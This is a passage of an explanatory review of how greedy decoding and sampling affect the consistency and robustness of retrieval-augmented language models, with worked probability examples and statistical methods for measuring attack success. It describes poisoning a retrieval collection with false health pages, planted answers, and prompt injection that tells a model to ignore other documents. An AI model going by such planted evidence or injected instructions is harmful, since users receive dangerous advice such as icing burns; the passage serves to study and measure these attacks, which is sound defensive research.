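# Greedy and sampled decoding in retrieval-augmented generation: effects on consistency and on robustness to misleading evidence

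## How a retrieval-augmented system chooses its words, and how evidence can mislead it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving documents fetched for that question. Developers use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, has gaps and goes out of date. The documents fill some of those gaps, but anyone who can get a page into the collection they come from gains some influence over the answer.

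The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Developers can often switch between the two with a single setting. When some of the documents are wrong, this choice could have two effects that are easily confused. It could raise or lower the average rate of wrong answers, or it could leave that rate unchanged and affect only how wrong answers are spread across repeated attempts, so that a user who asks the same question twice gets different answers.

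### From a question to a prompt

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, gives "Should I apply ice to a burn?" as the sample from a set of fifty health questions. (TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of tests for search systems.) The right answer is no, though many people use ice anyway. The NHS's *Treatment* page on burns and scalds recommends cool or lukewarm running water for 20 minutes and rules out ice, and the American Burn Association warns that ice can worsen the damage.

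*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, divides the standard system into two stages. In the retrieval stage, an encoder turns the question and every document into vectors, a similarity function scores each document against the question, and the retriever returns the top k documents, commonly five or ten. The system then puts those documents into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer it. In the generation stage, the model writes a reply to the whole prompt.

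The similarity score doesn't measure truth, so a page recommending ice for burns is about as similar to the question as a page warning against it. Clarke and his co-authors ran a plain keyword search over a crawl of about a billion web pages and compared its rankings with two ideal orderings, one of helpful documents and one of harmful ones. The rankings matched the harmful ordering slightly better (0.144) than the helpful one (0.122). A RAG system can therefore take in bad medical advice even when no attacker is involved.

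### Picking the next token

The model reads the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The system converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out in their survey of decoding methods:

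P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each token affects the choice of all the later ones, so if the reply on burns opens with "Yes", the rest will usually explain how to apply the ice.

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the softmax function, with a temperature T that divides the scores first. For a token i with score zᵢ:

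p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only four tokens could open the reply, with invented scores of 2.3 for "No", 1.8 for "Yes", 1.1 for "Ice" and 0 for "It". At T = 1 the exponentials are 9.97, 6.05, 3.00 and 1, which add up to 20.03, so "No" has a probability of 9.97 / 20.03, or 50%. At T = 0.5 every score doubles, the exponentials become 99.5, 36.6, 9.0 and 1, and "No" rises to 68%. At T = 2 every score halves, the exponentials become 3.16, 2.46, 1.73 and 1, and "No" falls to 38%.

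| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2.3 | 68% | 50% | 38% | 62% | 52% |
| Yes | 1.8 | 25% | 30% | 29% | 38% | 32% |
| Ice | 1.1 | 6% | 15% | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| It | 0 | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens by probability. In this example, the runner-up, "Yes", stays between 25% and 30% across these temperatures. As the temperature rises, most of the probability that "No" loses goes to the two least likely tokens.

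Sampling approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks towards 0, and approaches an even draw among all tokens as T grows without limit (*BEAVER*, 2025, appendix on decoding). The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding. In this example, that setting should in theory produce "No" on every run, but Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that the output of hosted models still varies.

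Most sampling systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. Wang and colleagues explain that a fixed k keeps too many tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them and too few when it is spread out, whereas the top-p set shrinks or grows to match. If the system applies temperature first, a threshold of 0.9 keeps two of the four tokens above at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four at T = 2. Neither method removes "Yes" at any of those temperatures, because truncation is meant to remove very unlikely tokens, and a wrong answer with a probability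 of 30% is not one of them.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can lead to a less probable answer overall. Suppose "No" has a probability of 50% and "Yes" 30%. If the most probable continuation after "No" has a probability of 40%, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If the most probable continuation after "Yes" has a probability of 90%, the total is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Greedy decoding would still choose "No". Beam search can return the "Yes" answer because it keeps several partial answers as it goes and returns the one with the highest total. It is as deterministic as greedy decoding. Beam search suits translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, but developers of conversational systems have largely stopped using it. Other methods alter the scores before picking a token. Contrastive decoding, for example, does this by comparing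 two sets of scores.

*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 decoding methods on five medical tasks, with 100 examples each and no retrieval or misleading documents. It scored the output mainly by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The deterministic methods scored higher by a median of 0.0029, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Some gaps were wider. On question answering with one medical model, beam search scored 0.42, greedy decoding 0.38 and top-k sampling 0.31. However, word overlap is a crude guide to whether medical advice is right. The sampling scores also depend on settings, and the random methods all ran at T = 1 except in the test of temperature itself.

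Retrieved documents change the scores before any decoding rule applies. If a page recommending ice added one point to the score of "Yes" in the example, the probability of "Yes" would rise to 54% at T = 1 and that of "No" would fall to 33%, so greedy decoding would now always open with "Yes".

### Kinds of misleading evidence

Some retrieved passages mislead only by being useless, because they are irrelevant or damaged. Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025), in *TempPerturb-Eval*, made such passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They replaced supporting sentences with irrelevant ones from the same article, deleted sentences, or masked the names in them. The equivalent for burns would be a first-aid page that has lost its sentence about ice. Such a passage takes support away from the right answer without suggesting another, so the model has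 to rely on its parametric knowledge or guess.

A passage that asserts a falsehood gives the model a rival answer. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes such passages from random ones in its experiments. Its false passages are fluent and on topic, but replace a key name with another of the same type. A web page that calls ice the best first aid for burns is also a false passage, whether its author was mistaken or malicious. If someone writes the page to change the system's answer, it is adversarial evidence, and the wrong answer they intend is the planted answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also built attacks in which the planted answer follows only when the model combines the attacker's passage with true ones already in the collection. A filter that inspects passages one at a time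 might miss these attacks.

Other passages contain instructions for the model, such as to ignore the remaining documents and answer yes. Tran and colleagues class this as prompt injection and distinguish it from poisoning the collection with false evidence. Training a model to disregard commands inside documents does not protect it from a page containing the false claim, in a calm, medical tone, that ice is good for burns. An instruction may also succeed by overriding the evidence altogether, so results on one kind of attack are weak grounds for predictions about the other.

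### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. An answer to a yes-or-no health question is right if it gives the correct verdict, but that verdict has to be extracted from a paragraph of prose. Comparing the text with a short reference answer doesn't work, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because a long answer can be correct without matching the reference word for word. Researchers now often use a second language model to extract the verdict.

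Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. The usual shortcut is to search the answer for the planted text, but this also counts answers that mention the planted claim and reject it, such as "No, although one of the pages recommends applying ice". Dahal and Xiong scored the same 100 HotpotQA answers in two ways, with one planted passage per question and no defence. Text matching gave 60 successes. Using a model to judge whether each answer endorsed the planted claim gave 35, with 9 more uncertain. By text matching, the defence TrustRAG appeared to have no effect, with 60 successes before and after, but it cut judged endorsements from 35 to 11.

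Abstention, where the system declines to answer, needs its own count because a reply such as "the sources conflict, please ask a pharmacist" is neither accurate nor a success for the attacker. A system that always abstained would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but be useless, so a falling ASR is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall too.

To measure consistency across runs, which none of these numbers measures, Atil and colleagues define a total agreement rate as the share of questions on which all N runs agree. They calculate it once for the raw text and once for the answer extracted from the text, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" disagree in wording but agree in substance. The two rates can differ widely. On one multiple-choice task, GPT-4o at temperature 0 chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of questions, but there was no question for which all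 ten runs produced identical text. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a milder case, in which 1% to 7% of outputs differed in wording but over 99% were equivalent in meaning. Such differences don't matter to someone with a burnt hand if the meaning is the same, but they may cause errors in software that parses the reply.

Agreement is not accuracy, either. A system that recommends ice on every run has perfect consistency.

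### How far documents alone can move an answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly documents can mislead a model. It used 22 questions on COVID-19 treatments from TREC 2020 and 27 on general health from TREC 2021, each with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. The researchers skipped the search step and gave the model one document at a time to isolate that document's effect. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the verdict from each answer.

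They added six sorts of adversarial document, all written by language models. Two restate an existing harmful page in new words. "Fact inversion" flips the claims in a helpful page. Two more imitate examples of harmful pages, taken either from other questions or from the same one. For the "Liar" documents a model received only the question and the wrong verdict, and wrote the most convincing page it could from scratch. These are GPT-4.1's results on the 27 general health questions in neutral wording:

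| Document in the prompt | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 74.1–100 |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 96.5–99.6 |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 30.9–45.1 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9% | 56.8–69.0 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7% | 54.6–66.8 |
| Fact inversion | 34.5% | 28.4–40.6 |
| Imitation, examples from other questions | 20.5% | 15.7–26.2 |
| Imitation, examples from the same question | 6.1% | 3.1–9.2 |
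| Liar | 4.4% | 1.7–7.0 |

One ordinary misleading web page lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy by 51 percentage points. A Liar document lowers it by more than 84, on questions that the model mostly answers correctly without retrieved documents. The other five models did no better with Liar documents, answering between 0.4% and 2.6% of the questions correctly. The models did better on the COVID-19 questions, where GPT-4.1 answered 19.2% correctly when given a Liar document, perhaps because developers had put a lot of effort into training against pandemic misinformation.

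The intervals look a little too narrow. Their width matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but the 175 answers given with harmful pages all concern the same 27 questions. Wider intervals would still clearly support an effect of 50 or 80 points, but they might not support a difference of five points between two types of document.

Testing with a single document is also harsh, since real systems supply several. When Amirshahi and colleagues added a helpful page to a Liar document, with the question worded to lean towards the truth, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 1.7% to 39.1% with the helpful page first and 45.0% with it second. With ten passages, eight of them helpful, accuracy was close to 100%. When a ranking model chose the ten passages, accuracy on the neutral questions was 13.0%. That figure probably overstates the danger outside the laboratory, because more than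 three quarters of the documents in the pool it chose from were adversarial.

The user's phrasing also affects accuracy. With a harmful page in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 50.9% of questions correctly when the wording favoured the correct answer and 32.6% when it favoured the wrong one.

The master's thesis *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) extends the work to checking scientific claims and news rumours with five models. The models often reversed their verdicts when the documents took the opposite side, which suggests that the stance of the evidence affects their verdicts more than its quality does.

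The health study did not compare decoding methods, and the paper gives no temperature. Its percentages correspond to one answer for each pairing of question and document, so they do not measure how often a second run would have given a different answer. A decoding rule that shifted accuracy by five points would matter to a hospital, but that shift would be about a tenth of the effect the study found from putting one harmful web page into GPT-4.1's prompt.

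## What probability theory predicts, and what a fair comparison needs

For any given chance that a document misleads a model, we can use probability theory to predict how greedy decoding and sampling would differ. For example, the same kind of attack can make sampling look safer on one set of questions and greedy decoding look safer on another. But we can't use the theory to work out how often a Liar document would have misled GPT-4.1 on a second run.

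### A model with two answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the correct one and the planted one, and the first token settles which of them the model gives. Let p be the probability of the planted answer at T = 1, with the misleading document already in the prompt. If p is above one half, greedy decoding gives the planted answer on every run. If p is below one half, it never does. Sampling at T = 1 gives the planted answer on a fraction p of runs. At other temperatures, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

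p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p = 0.6 and T = 0.5, this comes to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Raising the temperature moves p towards one half, and lowering it moves p towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Here are the results for four questions:

| Probability of planted answer at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
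| 0.6 | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| Average attack success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 100% | 77% | 67% | 57% |

On the question with p = 0.6, greedy decoding always gives the planted answer, while sampling at T = 1 gives the correct answer four times in ten. On the question with p = 0.1, greedy decoding is always right, and sampling is wrong one time in ten at T = 1 and one time in four at T = 2.

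Decoding affects how often two runs give the same answer to a question. Users would notice this, but a researcher who measured only the average ASR would miss it, because that is 50% in every column. Two runs match if both give the planted answer or both give the correct one, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over the four questions, that is 67% at T = 1, against 100% for greedy decoding.

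Sampling at a very low temperature is not quite the same as greedy decoding, because it makes unlikely tokens rarer without ruling any of them out (*When are likely answers right?*, 2026). At T = 0.1, a planted answer with p = 0.6 appears on 98% of runs, but one with p = 0.52 appears on only 69%. If a study uses T = 0.1 and treats the output as fixed, its answers should still flip between runs on some questions where the two answers are nearly tied.

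### How the mix of questions moves the average

The average stays at 50% in the table only because the four values of p are symmetrical around 0.5. Suppose instead that three questions have p = 0.4 and one has p = 0.9. Sampling at T = 1 gives an average ASR of 52.5%, and greedy decoding gives 25%, since it yields the planted answer only on the question with p = 0.9. If three questions have p = 0.6 and one has p = 0.1, sampling gives 47.5% and greedy decoding gives 75%. The two sets of questions differ by 5 points under sampling and by 50 points under greedy decoding.

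Greedy decoding rounds the probability that an attack succeeds on each question to 0 or 1, so it tends to make weak attacks look weaker and strong attacks look stronger.

The same arithmetic applies to tests without an attacker. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considered a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Switching from T = 1 to T = 0 leaves the expected score at 50% but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chance instead varies evenly from one third to 1, the same switch raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, because three quarters of that range lies above one half. Miller therefore advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores. Miller makes an exception for studies meant to show how the model behaves at the new temperature, and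 a decoding comparison is such a study.

The rounding also limits what readers can infer from a result with no stated temperature. With Liar documents, GPT-4.1 answered 4.4% of the general health questions correctly. If those answers were sampled at T = 1, the two-answer model puts greedy accuracy between 0 and 9%. If they came from greedy decoding, the planted answer's probability on most questions could have been 99% or only 51%, and at 51% sampling would have given the correct answer about half the time.

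### Answers with more than one wording

The same answer can start with different tokens, so greedy decoding can choose the less likely answer. Suppose the planted answer always starts with the same token, which has a probability of 0.4, while the correct answer can start with either of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. Sampling at T = 1 gives the correct answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always gives the planted one. In this example, lowering the temperature raises the planted answer's share from 40% at T = 1 to 47% at T = 0.5 and 61% at T = 0.25.

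Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the underlying problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't an option, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". They thought the problem less serious when a model writes freely, because the text will probably be valid as long as most of the probability goes to valid wordings. This is true of sampling but not of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step without adding up the probabilities of the valid wordings.

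*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for when the split can matter. If the other wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two candidates, they can't change which answer wins. In the example above, the planted opening leads each correct opening by 0.1, and the remaining correct opening has 0.3, so the split changes the result. If the planted answer had 0.8 and the two correct openings had 0.1 each, the gap would be 0.7 and the split couldn't change the result.

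It also matters where in the text the wordings part. If both versions of the correct answer began with "No" and diverged later, "No" would have a probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding would choose it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give a two-token example in which greedy decoding misses the likeliest text, as it did with "No" and "Yes" in the burns example. One opening has a probability of 0.5, which divides into two texts at 0.25 each. Another has a probability of 0.4, all of which goes to a single text. (The figures add up to 0.9, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

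Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this problem, although Karan and Du say many people believe it does. To favour the most likely whole texts, a system would have to raise the probability of each complete text to a power and then add up the results for each opening. With squaring, the opening that leads to a single text gets 0.4² = 0.16, and the opening that leads to two texts gets 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead adds the probabilities for each opening before squaring, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, so it favours the opening that leads to two texts.

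Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text and still give the correct answer, as it does if the two texts at 0.25 both express that answer. This depends on whether the correct answer's probability is concentrated on one token at the point where the answers diverge. An attacker may have an advantage here, because several planted pages that repeat one phrase would probably concentrate the planted answer's probability on a single opening, whereas legitimate pages tend to word the correct answer in different ways.

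Abstention has a similar effect. If the planted answer has a probability of 0.4, the correct answer 0.35 and a refusal 0.25, greedy decoding always gives the planted answer, although sampling would give the correct answer or a refusal 60% of the time.

### Early tokens in long answers

In a long answer, the token that decides the outcome may come well before the conclusion. Suppose the model begins by citing one of two retrieved pages and picks the false one with probability 0.55. It then gives the planted answer 60% of the time if it cited the false page, and 5% of the time if it cited the other. Under sampling at T = 1, the probability of the planted answer is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 35%. Greedy decoding cites the false page and then takes the more likely continuation, so it gives the planted answer on every run.

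Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such turning points in the output of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They generated one answer, substituted other likely tokens at each position, and sampled many new endings from each. They then used a second language model to extract the final answer from every ending and tracked how the probability of each answer changed as the text grew.

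In one HotpotQA example, the original answer came from greedy decoding. Up to the 34th token, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer among the sampled endings. At that token the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, which was wrong. Sampling would have avoided this error on many runs. The researchers found many such forks across seven tasks, some at tokens as trivial as punctuation marks. Their experiments did not test misleading documents, so they do not show how often a false page creates a fork.

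Sampling can also produce a wrong answer that greedy decoding would avoid. If a response has 50 points at which a sampled token has a 1% chance of diverting the text to another conclusion, the chance of at least one diversion is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. All else being equal, a model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its verdict has more of these points than one that starts with "No". A diversion helps the user if greedy decoding would have produced the planted answer.

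### One attempt and several attempts

So far, ASR has meant the chance of success on one attempt. Some studies instead count an attack as successful if it works at least once in n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

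For the four questions in the table, five attempts at T = 1 give at least one planted answer 41%, 92%, 99% and almost 100% of the time, an average of 83%. Under greedy decoding the average remains 50%, because every attempt at a question gives the same answer. Sampling is therefore as safe as greedy decoding when measured on one attempt per question, but much more dangerous when measured on five.

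Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same divergence in real models. They gave Llama 2 chat models 100 requests that the models should refuse, under about 50 decoding settings, and drew 49 answers to each request under each setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rates for individual requests changed much more. As the temperature rose, many fell, while others increased from practically zero to a small chance. Those small chances add up quickly over 49 attempts, so the rate of at least one success increased.

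The 7-billion-parameter model fit this pattern less well, since its one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature. The experiment also used no retrieved documents, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The results are good evidence that the two measures can diverge, but weak evidence about how a current RAG system would respond to a page containing false information.

Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise an earlier comparison in which one attack got 392 attempts per request and the other got one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better.

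The right measure depends on the threat. Someone who plants a page recommending ice for burns usually can't rerun other people's questions, so the one-attempt rate describes this threat well. If 1,000 people ask and p = 0.1, about 100 of them get the bad advice with sampling at T = 1, and none do with greedy decoding. If p = 0.6, about 600 get it with sampling, and all 1,000 do with greedy decoding. The rate of at least one success is a better measure when an attacker can retry, or when a single bad answer in a long series would do irreversible damage.

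### Crossing decoding with evidence

To find out whether sampling makes a system more sensitive to misleading evidence, researchers need to test both decoding rules with both clean and misleading documents. Testing them only with misleading documents can give the wrong impression, as in this invented example:

| Decoding | Accuracy, clean evidence | Accuracy, misleading evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
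| Greedy | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Sampling | 86% | 35% | 51 points |

With misleading evidence, sampling is five points worse. But it's already four points worse with clean evidence, so misleading documents account for only one extra point. Statisticians call this extra loss the interaction:

Interaction = (clean − misleading, under sampling) − (clean − misleading, under greedy decoding)

A positive interaction means that bad evidence hurts performance more under sampling than under greedy decoding, and a negative one means the opposite. The five-point difference doesn't measure robustness, but it still matters to an operator who has to pick a setting.

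The rounding described earlier can produce an interaction of either sign. If a planted answer has a probability of 0.1 with clean documents and a weak attack raises it to 0.4, sampling loses 30 points of accuracy and greedy decoding loses none, so the interaction is +30. If a strong attack instead raises the probability to 0.6, sampling loses 50 points and greedy decoding loses 100, so the interaction is −50. Under each attack, the model's probabilities change by the same amount for both decoding rules.

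For this reason, a study should report results for individual questions as well as averages. Repeated sampled runs give an estimate of p for each question, and rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 gives a prediction for greedy decoding. If the prediction holds, rounding explains the difference between greedy and sampled decoding. If greedy decoding often gives a planted answer that sampling gives on only a third of runs, split wordings or early forks are the more likely explanation. The same estimates can be used to predict the performance of majority voting, which picks the most common of several sampled answers.

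### Keeping the documents fixed

Every experimental condition should use the same questions, documents, document order and prompt wording. In the health study, moving the helpful page from first to second place changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by about six points, which is as large as many plausible effects of decoding.

Researchers often have a language model write the attack documents, so these texts are random draws too and need particular care. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model write five false sentences for each claim in two fact-checking collections. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay sick leave to contractors. One of the false sentences against it cited internal audits that had supposedly found no such campaign.

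The model wrote these sentences at T = 0.3 with top-p sampling at 0.9, and the researchers did not fix a seed (a number that makes a sequence of random draws repeatable). They acknowledge that running their scripts again would produce different sentences, so they released all 58,385 and treat that fixed set as the benchmark. Anyone comparing decoding rules can likewise use one fixed set of attack documents for every cell. If each cell had newly generated documents, an unusually persuasive batch in the sampling cell would look like an effect of sampling.

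Fixing the documents makes a comparison fair, but it ties the result to one batch. Qazi and colleagues report the damage from their attack across 12 configurations using a single seed, and they warn readers not to use those figures for statistical comparisons between configurations. They used five seeds when testing defences. On the smaller collection, with one of the two retrievers, the average score was 0.556 with clean evidence and 0.519 with contaminated evidence. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.030 and 0.026, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown no drop.

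Those seeds varied the runs, but the attack texts stayed the same. The system also used a classifier, which picks a label and writes no text, so the study has no direct bearing on how greedy decoding compares with sampling. To draw conclusions about an attack method in general, researchers studying decoding would have to generate several batches of attack documents, use every batch in every cell, and check how much the result varied between batches.

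### Runs, questions and error bars

Results can vary because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and because the researchers might have picked different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

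Miller calculates how much repeated runs reduce variance when the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If a system is truly deterministic, ten greedy runs over 100 questions produce 1,000 answers but no more information than the first 100. At 50% accuracy, the correct standard error is 5 percentage points. Treating the answers as 1,000 independent observations gives 1.6 points, which would make small differences look convincing. Sampled runs have a milder form of the same problem, since the answers to an easy question will mostly be right. Clustering by question corrects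 for this by treating all the answers to one question as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

This correction can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper's method resamples whole questions, keeping all rewordings of each question together.

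### How many questions are enough

Suppose the true ASR is 46% under one rule and 52% under the other, which are the sort of figures that turn up in tests of prompt injection. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each rule gets its own set of questions and answers each question once, the number needed per rule is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.06² ≈ 1,085

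That makes about 2,170 questions in all. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses this kind of formula. The study by Amirshahi and colleagues had 27 general health questions. With that many questions per rule, such a test could reliably detect only differences of about 38 points or more.

Giving both rules the same questions helps a great deal, because hard questions tend to be hard under both. The calculation then depends on how often the rules disagree. Suppose they give different results on 20% of questions, with the attack succeeding only under the second rule on 13% and only under the first on 7%. The difference is still six points, but the number of questions needed falls to about 428:

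n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.06²) / 0.06² ≈ 428

Averaging over repeated runs removes some of the random disagreement, which further reduces the smallest difference a comparison can detect. In Miller's example with 198 shared questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. According to Wang, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models must typically be 11 points to be statistically significant with separate samples, 8 with paired samples, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

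The interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four cells. If all four have success rates near one half and use separate questions, detecting a six-point interaction takes roughly 2,170 questions per cell, about twice as many as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Pairing helps here too, since the researcher can calculate the interaction for each question and then average the results.

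Many studies compare more than two temperatures, which makes a large gap between some pair more likely to appear by chance. Five temperatures give ten pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends fitting a single statistical model to all the results, with a separate term for each question's difficulty, then correcting for the number of comparisons. *evalci* applies such a correction to every pair.

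### Checking the noise and counting refusals

As a precaution, researchers can run the same condition twice and compare the results as if they came from different conditions. Any difference is noise, so among pairs of answers that disagree, about as many should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) is a case where this check fails and the researcher reads the result as ordinary randomness. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B received 49 fact-checking questions, each with three retrieved passages. Fasolino altered none, one, two or all three passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The model answered each question twice at T = 0.1, once from the clean passages and once from the altered copy.

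In the cells with no altered passages, the two sets of answers should have been about equally accurate. In the first version of the paper, one set was 78.2% accurate and the other 69.4%. Fasolino attributed the difference to decoding noise and a strict keyword matcher. But the percentages imply that, out of 147 pairs, 14 changed from right to wrong and one changed from wrong to right. If each of those 15 changes were equally likely to go either way, 14 or more would go from right to wrong in about one in 2,000 experiments. The true probability is higher because the 147 pairs reused 37 distinct questions, but decoding noise was still a poor explanation.

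Fasolino later concluded that the instrumentation was faulty and repeated the measurement with a separate seed for each generation and a proper control. When the evidence was the same, 88.4% of the paired answers were now identical, and the remaining changes were balanced. The new version withdraws four earlier claims, including a ranking of the three kinds of alteration. It also resamples the 37 distinct questions, whereas the first version resampled all 49 entries, including duplicates.

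The first version also reported a "fooled rate", the share of all runs in which the model answered correctly from the clean passages but not from the altered copy. The revised version scores runs by the alterations that actually took effect, and its fooled rates are much higher wherever at least one passage changed:

| Altered passages | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
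| 1 of 3 | 15.0% | 35.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 25.9% | 54.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 34.0% | 72.0% |

The fooled rate includes answers in which the model abstained, which the revised version counts separately from answers that repeat the false claim. The model repeated substituted names and numbers in 15.2% of cases and repeated inserted negations in 1.1%, though the automatic check for negations probably missed some. Abstentions rose with every additional altered passage. Repetition of the false claim peaked when only some of the passages were altered and fell when all three were, because more of the answers became abstentions.

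A decoding comparison needs the same separation. If sampling changed ten of every hundred responses from the planted answer to a refusal, ASR would fall by ten points and accuracy would not change. If those ten responses had been correct under greedy decoding, only accuracy would fall, by the same amount.

Scoring errors can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge misses more successes in one system and raises more false alarms in the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Sampling at a high temperature can produce rambling or garbled text, which a judge may well misread more often than greedy output. Researchers should therefore check some verdicts by hand in every cell, including those with clean evidence.

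## Experiments that vary temperature while the evidence is damaged or slanted

In a study presented at the language-resources conference LREC in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues varied the temperature with both intact and damaged evidence. They drew 600 questions from HotpotQA. Half were bridge questions, which require the model to identify a person or thing before finding a fact about it, and half asked for a comparison of two things of the same kind. The researchers skipped the search step and gave the model the two to four Wikipedia sentences needed to answer each question, either intact or with some replaced, deleted or stripped of names. When they damaged the evidence, they altered a third or half of it: one sentence out of two or three, or two out of four.

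Five models answered every question three times at each of 11 temperatures, from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner. They repeated this for each of four versions of the evidence, giving 396,000 answers in total.

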